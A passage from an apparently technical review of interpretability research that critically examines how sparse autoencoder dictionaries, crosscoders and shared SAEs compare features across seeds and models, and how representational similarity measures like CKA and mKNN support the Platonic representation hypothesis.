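The difference from random pairs is good evidence that pairing by activity also captures something about direction. If a latent's direction were unrelated to when it was active, the paired and shuffled scores would be about the same. But the scores can't establish that the individual features match. The researchers selected pairs for correlated activity and shared keywords, so some resemblance was guaranteed, and the discarded 80% do not contribute to the result. The correlation filter was also lenient, removing only pairs below 0.1. Pairs with well-correlated activity can also have a low score. Lan and colleagues mention that pairs with an average activity correlation of 0.6 can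 have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

The SVCCA score may also reflect much less than a whole subspace. In further tests, Lan and colleagues compared small groups of latents about a single topic, such as time or emotions, in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. Shuffled pairs scored 0.05 for the 228 latents about time and 0.15 for the 24 about emotions. For $n$ random pairs, the expected absolute correlation between one direction in each model is about

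$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}},$$

which is 0.05 for 228 pairs and 0.16 for 24. The formula matches the shuffled scores for all their other topics to within 0.02. An average over several canonical directions would give random pairs a noticeably higher score, so the reported values seem to depend on a single direction in each model. If so, a score of 0.70 means that one dominant direction among the latents corresponds well, which would help to explain why RSA, which uses all the distances, is so much lower.

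RSA reached only 0.25 between a Gemma-1 model and its instruction-tuned version, which should share most features. By that standard, 0.195 between two models of different sizes is not especially low.

The tests on single topics rule out the possibility that the method only matched latents by topic, such as medical latents with other medical latents. If it had, shuffling within a topic would have made little difference, but shuffling lowered the SVCCA score for time from 0.59 to 0.05 in the Pythia models. In the Gemma models, five of six topics passed the same test. The exception was countries, which had 21 latents.

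Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with SAEs trained on a version with random weights. The scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters, so the method does not find similarity everywhere. The test does not show whether two untrained models would resemble each other, and that comparison is needed to measure how much the text contributes.

Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs trained with different seeds on the same model, and the results varied widely. SAEs for the same layer of Pythia-70m had an average SVCCA score of 0.376, well below the 0.70 between two different Gemma models. For a one-layer model trained on children's stories, the score was 0.94. Lan and colleagues attribute the low Pythia score to weak SAEs, which they had trained on only 100 million tokens. A score between models should therefore be compared with a same-model score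 from SAEs of the same quality.

A shared seed can also distort such comparisons. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, that all its SAEs started from the same random seed. This probably has little effect on comparisons between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, because the two models' layers differ in width. But it could raise the measured similarity between a model and its fine-tuned version, because their SAEs may start from the same directions.

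### Is there a correct dictionary to find?

Dictionaries may depend on the seed because a layer has no uniquely best dictionary, or because it has one that training usually misses. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a useful way of dividing up a layer's activity rather than as a list of the features the model truly uses. They attribute the disagreement between seeds to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima. Having many local optima doesn't by itself rule out a correct dictionary, since one optimum could still be better than all the others.

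Leask and colleagues argue more directly against the existence of a correct dictionary. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be divided further. To test completeness, they moved latents between GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes. Many latents in an SAE with 1,536 latents had close counterparts in one with 768, but 657 did not, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding these 657 latents to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed information.

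To test whether the latents were atomic, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE rebuilt each of 49,152 latents from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. For example, it divided a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given such a list of parts, a language model picked the matching latent out of five 73% of the time. However, the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so these decompositions omit nearly half of what distinguishes the original latents.

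Leask and colleagues illustrate composite latents with inputs that combine one of three colours with one of three shapes. A small SAE can represent these inputs with six latents, two active at a time. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". A penalty on activity favours this second solution because only one latent is active at a time. Two networks with identical features could therefore yield dictionaries of different granularity.

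The usual threshold, a cosine of 0.7, can't reliably distinguish a feature from an equal mixture of that feature and one other. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally long, their sum, the direction for "blue square", has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a match. The features' activations are less similar. If all nine combinations of color and shape are equally common, the activations of "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of 0.5.

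Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They assume that a model's representation of each input $x$ has the form

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where the columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ features and $z(x)$ has at most $K$ active entries, none of them negative. They also assume that $A$ approximately preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, as in compressed sensing, and that the inputs cover enough combinations of features. They then consider other dictionaries that meet the same condition on lengths and reproduce the activity exactly. They prove that one with $M$ latents, at most $K$ of them active at a time, must be the same as $A$ and $z$ apart from order. None can make do with fewer than $K$ active latents, and one with fewer than $M$ latents in total must sometimes use at least $2K$.

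Actual SAEs are too small to contain every feature and never reconstruct activity exactly, so Peng and colleagues add a second theorem. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $m$ most common. Under further conditions on the data, a sufficiently good dictionary of size $m$ recovers every feature with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

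where $C$ is a constant. Common features should therefore appear in every dictionary, while rare ones come and go. The guarantee can be weak. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, a dictionary of 10,000 latents is guaranteed to recover a number on the order of 100, although simulations recovered many more than the theorem requires.

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The principal components of the same data usually shared none, and never more than 15%. Both tests compare dictionaries for the same model, so they support common structure within each model, not between the two.

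The theory fits the finding that unstable latents tend to activate rarely, and it explains why larger dictionaries overlap less, since their extra latents go to rarer features. It fits less well with Paulo and Belrose's finding that a significant number of unmatched latents were active more often than latents shared by all nine SAEs. The unmatched latents could be mixtures of atomic features, but the theory would need to predict when such mixtures appear.

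The two sides also disagree about why features split in larger dictionaries. In one example, Peng and colleagues found that the latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed more active latents in the smaller SAEs, so they suggest that splitting may come from allowing too few active latents. Leask and colleagues' SAEs kept only about 35 to 44 latents active at every size, whereas Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in their largest. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62% to 50%.

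Even under the theory's assumptions, training may fail to find the right dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers have little understanding of whether the dictionaries SAEs learn allow a unique sparse description of each input. It also argues that the usual, nearly linear encoder is too simple to compute the solutions that are guaranteed to be unique.

### Stability without correctness

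Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that an SAE has found the correct dictionary, just as seed dependence doesn't prove that there isn't one. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measures stability as the average cosine between two dictionaries' directions under the best one-to-one pairing. On the image model DINOv2, TopK SAEs scored 0.54. Fel and colleagues tentatively interpret values near 0.5 as a sign that half the concepts recur and half are new. Every latent matching moderately well could produce the same average, so a distribution of cosines like Paulo and Belrose's is more informative.

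Their alternative restricts each direction to stay close to a weighted average of real activations:

$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The rows of $C$ are 32,000 typical activations found by clustering, the weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction. This raised stability to 0.93 and left the explained variance almost unchanged, at 89.3% compared with 89.5%.

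Some of this agreement may come from the initialization. In the published pseudocode, $W$ starts as an identity matrix, so each latent starts at one of the cluster centres. Two runs that use the same centres therefore start from the same dictionary, and they would agree perfectly even if training changed nothing.

Fel and colleagues therefore needed evidence that doesn't depend on stability. To get it, they showed vision models collages of four objects and tested whether a single latent could indicate the presence of each type of object. The restricted SAEs averaged about 94% to 96% accuracy, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK SAEs. The objects are known, but they are also visible items chosen by the researchers, so the test doesn't establish that the method recovers all the features a model uses.

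Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, separate good reconstruction from reproducible latents in another way. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion. The table gives the share of matched latents for Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
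|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input. Reconstruction was close to the reference with far fewer than 500 million tokens, so two SAEs can reconstruct a layer's activations about equally well with mostly different latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge as the data grow, but only if the best dictionary is unique and training finds it, and both conditions are in dispute.

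Their percentages probably overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 latents in each dictionary, this would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights.

### Interpreting a match rate between networks

Suppose 30% of the latents in a dictionary trained on network A have a match in a dictionary trained on network B. If two dictionaries trained separately on A also match at only 30%, the match between A and B is what we would expect from two networks with identical features. Without this control, a reader might conclude that the networks share less than a third of their features.

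A simple model makes the correction explicit. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a training run on A finds feature $i$. If runs are independent and each latent corresponds to one feature, the expected match rate between two runs on A is approximately

$$r = \frac{\sum_i q_i^2}{\sum_i q_i}.$$

Now suppose that B has a fraction $u$ of A's features, unrelated to how easy they are to find, and that its SAE finds those features with the same probabilities. The match rate between the networks is then $c = ur$, so

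$$u = \frac{c}{r}.$$

If the match rate were 42% for dictionaries trained on the same network and 30% for dictionaries trained on different networks, the estimated share of common features would be 71%. The calculation weights each feature by $q_i^2$, where $q_i$ is its chance of appearing in a run, so a feature with a 10% chance counts a hundredth as much as one that always appears. The estimate therefore depends mostly on features that SAEs find easily and provides little information about those they rarely find.

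Both rates must also come from the same pairing rule. Paulo and Belrose's 42% can't serve as the control for a comparison between networks, because it is based on matching directions, and matches between networks have to be based on activity. The two criteria can disagree even within one network. If a feature such as "jazz" is active only when "music" is, an SAE can subtract some of the music direction from the jazz direction and increase the music latent's activity to compensate. Peng and colleagues show that this leaves the reconstruction unchanged and keeps both latents active on the same inputs as before. If the two directions are perpendicular and of equal length, subtracting twice the music direction lowers the cosine between the old and new jazz directions to 0.45, so the old and new jazz latents would fail to match by direction despite having identical activity.

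Matching directions or activity also doesn't guarantee that two latents affect the model in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test of their effects on the output. In DINOv2, the share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

A more informative design would train several SAEs on each network and look for matches only for latents that recur within their own network. If a latent appears in only one of nine runs on A, its absence from a dictionary for B is no evidence of a difference, because most dictionaries for A lack it too. If it appears in all nine runs on A and in none on B, the seed is unlikely to explain the difference. Even then, B may represent the feature too weakly for its SAEs to learn a latent for it, or the SAEs may split it among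 several latents. Checking whether a weighted sum of B's neurons can reproduce the latent's activity would help distinguish these cases from one in which B lacks the feature.

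## Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Separately trained SAEs learn different sets of latents even on a single network, which makes it hard to match latents between networks afterwards. Some researchers avoid the matching by training one dictionary on several networks together. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 500 is the same dictionary entry for all of them. But the training objective then influences which latents look shared, and it can make them look more or less shared than they are.

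### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary of this kind, the crosscoder. For models A and B with activity $h^A$ and $h^B$ on the same input, it computes one list of latent activities from both models and rebuilds each model's activity from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{m} W^m_{\mathrm{enc}}h^m + b\Big), \qquad \hat h^m = W^m_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b^m.$$

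Training minimises

$$\sum_m \lVert h^m-\hat h^m\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\big),$$

where $d_i^m$ is the direction of latent $i$ in model $m$. The lengths of the two directions then label the latent:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 marks the latent as shared, while a value near 1 or 0 marks it as specific to A or B.

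Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents separated clearly into those shared by both models and those specific to one, with only 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model. The fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights, so this result is weak evidence about networks trained separately.

The label "shared" also doesn't guarantee that both models have the same feature, because each latent has a single activity value for both models. Suppose A has a dog feature and B has none, but B has a leash feature that is active in half of all dog photographs. If no other latent represents leashes, a latent that detects dogs from A's activity can still reduce B's error by adding half of the leash direction to B's reconstruction. If both features have directions of length 1, and ignoring the penalty,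 $r$ is 1/1.5, or 0.67, which is closer to shared than to exclusive.

### Universal sparse autoencoders

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, compute the latents from one model at a time. At each training step they pick a model $i$ at random, encode its activity $H^i$, and ask every model's decoder to rebuild its own activity from the result:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j}\big\lVert H^j - \mathrm{TopK}\big((H^i-b^i)W^i_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)D^j\big\rVert_F.$$

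Every model therefore has its own activity for each latent, and researchers can compare them. Thasarathan and colleagues did this for DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images and captions) and a vision transformer trained on class labels, with 6,144 latents. They scored each latent by its firing entropy,

$$e_k = \frac{\sum_m q_m \log(1/q_m)}{\log M},$$

where $q_m$ is the share of latent $k$'s activations that occur in model $m$, and $M$ is the number of models. More than 1,000 latents had the maximum score of 1. A second group had scores around 0.6, close to the 0.63 expected of a latent that two models use equally and the third never uses. Latents with low entropy included some that responded only in DINOv2, to converging perspective lines and tilted views.

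A latent can have an entropy of 1 and still respond to different image patches in each model, because the score uses only totals. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore measured how often a latent's activations in one model coincided with its activations in the other two. This averaged only 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the vision transformer and 34% for SigLIP, although some of the most important latents reached 50% to 80%.

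Thasarathan and colleagues then compared the universal dictionary with SAEs trained on each model alone. Between 23% and 38% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, while random vectors had none. They take the low overlap as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss, but it doesn't establish this without a same-model control.

### Why training favours common latents

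*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains why a crosscoder with too few latents learns shared latents more readily than latents exclusive to one model. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once for each model, but it also reduces two reconstruction errors. Its net benefit is therefore twice that of an otherwise similar exclusive latent. An exclusive latent can match that benefit only by activating on more inputs, which makes it respond to unrelated things.

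Artificial data with known features supported this. With 700 features and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. In real models, where SAEs are too small to hold every feature, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found the same preference in training curves. They generated activity from 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two artificial models. Three crosscoder designs all learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Their own design reduces the delay by reserving some latents for each model and keeping those latents' decoder weights for the other model at zero. It usually recovered more of the exclusive concepts but also produced more false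 positives. The reserved latents exist whether or not the models differ, so their number doesn't measure how much the models differ.

To test exclusivity in real models separately from the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They steered one model with a latent's direction and the other with the mapped direction, and a language model judged how similar the effects were. The effects of the reserved latents failed to transfer more often than those of the most one-sided latents in a standard crosscoder. One reserved latent controlled how closely Qwen followed Chinese government positions. A failed transfer does not prove that a latent is exclusive to one model, because the linear map may have lost a direction that both models have.

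### Why a common latent can look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the penalty in the crosscoder's loss causes the opposite error.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a latent's direction from the model where it is weaker. Suppose a latent has activity 1 whenever its feature is present, and the feature has strength $s$ in some model. The best length $d$ for that model's direction minimises $(s-d)^2+\lambda d$, which gives

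$$d=\max\big(s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\big).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.4 and a feature has a strength of 1 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, the resulting lengths are 0.8 and 0. The latent then looks exclusive to the first model, although both models have the feature.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a common feature with a separate latent for each model. One shared latent with a direction of length 1 in each model adds $2\lambda f$ to the loss, and two exclusive latents with the same activity add $\lambda f$ each. The reconstruction is also the same, so the total loss is equal in both cases, provided that the crosscoder has spare latents.

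To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measure how well a supposedly exclusive latent explains the other model's activity. For a latent $j$ that seems specific to the chat version of a model, they compute

$$\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\lVert \beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} - h^{\mathrm{base}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

and divide it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Applying the test separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error tells decoupling from shrinkage.

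A standard crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B classified 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. When Minder and colleagues used BatchTopK instead of the penalty, most of the chat-only latents passed. However, BatchTopK favours shared latents, because a shared latent takes up only one of the limited number of active places, while two exclusive copies take up two.

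Minder and colleagues tested the labels by adding chat-specific latents to the base model's activity and passing the result through the chat model's later layers. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens measured, while the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the latents that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest.

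Their test inserts the chat model's direction into the base model, which makes sense only because fine-tuning preserves the base model's coordinates. For separately trained networks, researchers would have to fit a new direction in the second network for each latent.

### A dictionary for four language models

*SharedSAE* describes a dictionary of 32,768 latents trained on four base models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers cut each text into stretches that end at a token boundary in all four models. Each model $m$ has an encoder that produces latent activities $a_m$, and the models normally choose the 128 active latents together:

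$$I=\mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\Big).$$

The division stops one model from dominating the choice. Without it, Gemma had 93% of the vote because its activity is so much larger. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents alone, so that the dictionary also works when only that model is running. The loss, apart from a small term that revives unused latents, is

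$$\frac1N\sum_m E(h_m,\hat h_m)+\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\ne m'}E(h_{m'},\hat h_{m\to m'}),$$

where $E$ is the relative squared error, $N$ is the number of models and $\hat h_{m\to m'}$ is the activity of model $m'$ rebuilt from the latents of model $m$.

With each model selecting alone, the dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average. Separate SAEs explained 83.1%, and a universal SAE trained on the same text explained 76.0%. Good reconstruction alone wouldn't show that the latents mean the same thing in each model, because separate encoders and decoders could use latent 500 for dogs in one model and commas in another. The researchers therefore correlated each latent's activity between models:

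| Latents compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs for different models, best matches | 0.45 |
| Two SAEs for the same model, different seeds, best matches | 0.77 |
| Shared dictionary, each model selects alone | 0.79 |
| Shared dictionary, models select together | 0.90 |

The last row overstates the agreement because joint selection forces the models to activate the same latents. In SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, the median fell from 0.94 under joint selection to 0 when latents were selected separately for each model. In the two rows above the last, different models agree slightly better in a shared dictionary than one model agrees with itself across two SAEs. Joint training thus removes disagreement that comes from the SAEs rather than the models.

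Joint training also increases the agreement between the models' latents. In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the second term of the loss, which trains each model's latents to reconstruct the other models' activity. Each model's reconstruction of its own activity hardly changed, but the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the variance that one model's latents explained in another fell from 60% to 4%. Evidently, many dictionaries fit the four models about equally well, and this term selects one in which the models agree. The remaining correlation of 0.70 doesn't measure agreement independent of the training method either, because latents were still selected jointly across the models.

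Tests of what the latents mean gave mixed results. The researchers labelled 90 latents separately for each of the four models, using that model's strongest activations, and all four labels named the same concept for 88 of the latents. However, most of the 90 came from candidates chosen partly for correlated activity. In an automatic evaluation of 100 latents sampled by frequency, each shared label was paired with each model, and only 10.6% of the pairs met the clarity threshold. Separate SAEs did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%.

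Very few latents appeared to belong to only one model. Of the 1,397 that seemed specific to one model on 20,000 tokens, 305 still did on 100,000. Further checks found 24 latents that clearly responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. But this doesn't show that the models have few private features, because an objective that favours shared latents may leave private ones in the reconstruction error.

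### One SAE in an aligned space

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, align the models before training any SAE. They normalise each model's activity and pass it through a linear adapter and a small network common to all models, which gives a point $z_m$ in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A similar path leads back to each model. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cross}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contrast}}.$$

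The first two terms measure how well $z_m$ rebuilds the activity of model $m$ and of the other models. The third pulls points for the same text together and pushes points for different texts apart.

Kim and colleagues aligned Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models in this way, then trained one SAE with 32,768 latents on the common space, keeping 32 active per input. They measured the overlap between two models' active sets with the Jaccard index, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap ranged from 0.59 to 0.61, compared with about 0.001 for random sets. An overlap of 0.6 means that the two models share 24 of their 32 active latents.

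Much of this overlap comes from the adapters. If they mapped each text to exactly the same point for every model, the SAE would receive identical inputs and the overlap would be 1, whatever features the SAE had learned. The overlap therefore measures how closely the adapters aligned the models. The adapters can't have created all of the agreement, because it holds on texts not used for training, and the only part of the encoder that Kim and colleagues trained separately for each model is linear. The result is better evidence that the models share information up to a linear map than that separately trained SAEs would find the same latents.

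An OLMo model added later, which was not used to train the SAE, had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.61 with the other four models. However, Kim and colleagues had trained OLMo's adapter to place each text at the average position of the other models' points, which should produce a similar overlap if the training succeeds.

They also screened the models in advance by fitting a linear map between each of nine candidates and Llama, keeping a candidate if the map usually identified the right text among 4,096. The maps for four candidates did so at least 98.6% of the time, and those for the other five at most 4.7%. Even for the four that passed, the maps explained only 35% to 44% of the variance. Failing the screen doesn't prove that a model has different features. Gemma-3-4B failed, but *SharedSAE* added a smaller Gemma 3 model to a frozen three-model dictionary and got 98% of the reconstruction quality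 of that model's own SAE.

### Controls for imposed sharing

Four kinds of control would help to separate sharing that training discovers from sharing that it imposes. The table lists which of them the studies report:

| Study | Untrained networks | Shuffled training pairs | Model added later | Intervention on latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | no | no | no | no |
| Thasarathan and colleagues | no | no | no | no |
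| Minder and colleagues | no | no | no | in the chat model |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | no | no | no | in both models |
| *SharedSAE* | no | no | yes | in all four models |
| Kim and colleagues | no | no | yes | no |

Training a shared dictionary on networks with random weights would measure how much agreement the inputs alone produce. These networks still carry information about which word they just received, so they could easily share latents for single words. Latents for abstract topics would be more informative if they appeared only in the trained networks.

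If the dictionary were trained on shuffled pairs, it would encode activity from different texts together, and any agreement that remained would come from the objective or the measure. *SharedSAE* instead shuffled latents of similar frequency after training. This lowered the correlations to about 0, but it removes agreement that training imposed as well as agreement that training discovered in the models. The effective number of models that use a latent fell only from 3.88 to 3.65 out of 4 after shuffling, so almost equal use across models is no evidence of shared meaning.

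Adding a model later is a weaker test than it appears, because both studies fitted the new model's encoder to reproduce latents already defined by the other models. Success on new text shows that the new model's activity contains the information needed to reproduce those latents. A stricter test would train an SAE on the new model alone and count how many of the shared latents reappear. A second SAE, trained on the same model with a different seed, would serve as a control for the effect of the seed.

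Evidence also comes from interventions, whose effects the training objective didn't directly reward. *SharedSAE* steered each model with that model's own direction for each of 12 latents. At the strength of a typical strong activation, the share of texts expressing the intended concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, while random latents changed it by at most 4. Directions for broad topics worked best, and those for single words or positions never did. For 280 latents, the paper also compared the 30 tokens that each model's direction promoted most. The median overlap between models was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched latents. Differences in language and spelling lower this figure. For example, one geology latent promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

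Successful steering shows that each network has a direction that affects its output in a similar way, which is a meaningful form of shared feature. It doesn't show that a dictionary trained on each network alone would contain that latent. Even if the latent was defined entirely by one network, a decoder fitted to another can learn the average change in activity that accompanies the concept, and adding such an average change is a common way to steer a model.

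## Similar geometry and the Platonic representation hypothesis

The geometry claim concerns only how each network relates inputs to one another, so it doesn't require a shared dictionary whose entries mean the same thing in every network. In its best-known version, the Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the networks come to represent the world that casts them.

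### What the hypothesis predicts

Huh and colleagues measure the alignment of two networks by how closely their kernels agree. A network's kernel is the table of inner products between its representations of the inputs. To compare an image model with a language model, they compute the image model's kernel from pictures and the language model's kernel from the pictures' captions.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives three reasons to expect this agreement to grow with capability. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks can get closer to the best possible representation, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

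They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of discrete events, and each modality records every event without losing any information. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from randomly chosen pairs. At the optimum, its inner products are

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

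where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If dogs and leashes occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. In this world, every event has exactly one picture and one word, so pictures and words have the same co-occurrence statistics. A network trained on either therefore arrives at the same kernel, up to a constant.

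Real captions omit most of what a picture shows, and many captions fit the same picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such cases, and suggest that the information two modalities share may limit how far their representations can align. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the claim that models share relational structure but rejects the claim about reality. It objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Huh and colleagues' proof supports the narrower conclusion that certain networks converge on the same co-occurrence statistics.

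### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models using 1,000 photographs of places. They measured similarity with mKNN, the share of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were. But the models also differed in design and training data. Well over half were small ResNet-18 networks, most of them trained on separate collections of real or synthetic images, while others were large vision transformers. The strong models may therefore have resembled one another partly because they had similar designs and training data.

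Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers trained with image classification, masked-image reconstruction, DINOv2 or CLIP. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest alignment score. Alignment rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. It was higher for CLIP, which learns from captions, and fell when CLIP was fine-tuned to classify images.

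The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. "Converging" therefore describes the trend in the results rather than the level of agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Longer captions raised the score, which suggests that part of the gap comes from what short captions leave out.

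Even a perfect score would not mean that two networks have matching neurons, as networks D and E showed, or matching dictionaries. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that dictionary methods, unlike comparisons of geometry, assume that only a few underlying factors are active at once.

### Width, depth and shuffled inputs

Huh and colleagues chose mKNN after finding only a very weak trend with CKA, which compares the whole kernel. Gröger and colleagues show that the raw scores of CKA and similar measures can rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated.

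Their first explanation concerns width. Over a finite set of $n$ inputs, two unrelated neurons almost never have a correlation of exactly zero. If the neurons have unit variance, their squared covariance averages $1/(n-1)$. Two layers with $d_x$ and $d_y$ neurons contain $d_xd_y$ such pairs, so the sum of squares that enters CKA's numerator has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

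where $C$ is the table of covariances between the two layers' neurons. After normalisation, the chance level of CKA is of order $d/n$ for layers of width $d$. This approximation holds only for layers much narrower than the number of inputs, because CKA can't exceed 1. If the responses are Gaussian and all neurons are uncorrelated, the calculation used earlier for random mixing gives a chance level of about $d/(n+d)$ at any width.

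The chance level of mKNN, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on width. For 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, the two formulas give these scores for unrelated layers:

| Width of both layers | Linear CKA | mKNN |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

In Huh and colleagues' comparison, the ratio of width to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the bottom row is not an extreme case. But trained layers usually have a few dominant directions, which lowers the chance level. Calculating that level from width alone would therefore overcorrect.

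The second explanation is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and keeping only the highest score from more pairs inflates the result. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 would be 3.2. Scores for neighbouring layers are not independent, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

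Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, $T$.
2. Shuffle the order of one model's inputs, so that captions no longer belong to their images. Use the same shuffle for all its layers, and find the maximum again.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that chance exceeds in only 5% of cases.
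4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a maximum CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20 after correction. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because scores corrected this way still rose with depth in simulations with unrelated layers.

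Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of language and vision models, with 204 pairs. CKA rose with the language model's performance before calibration but showed no systematic increase afterwards. The correlation between alignment and performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for mKNN. Video models showed a similar pattern, although mKNN rose clearly only for the larger ones.

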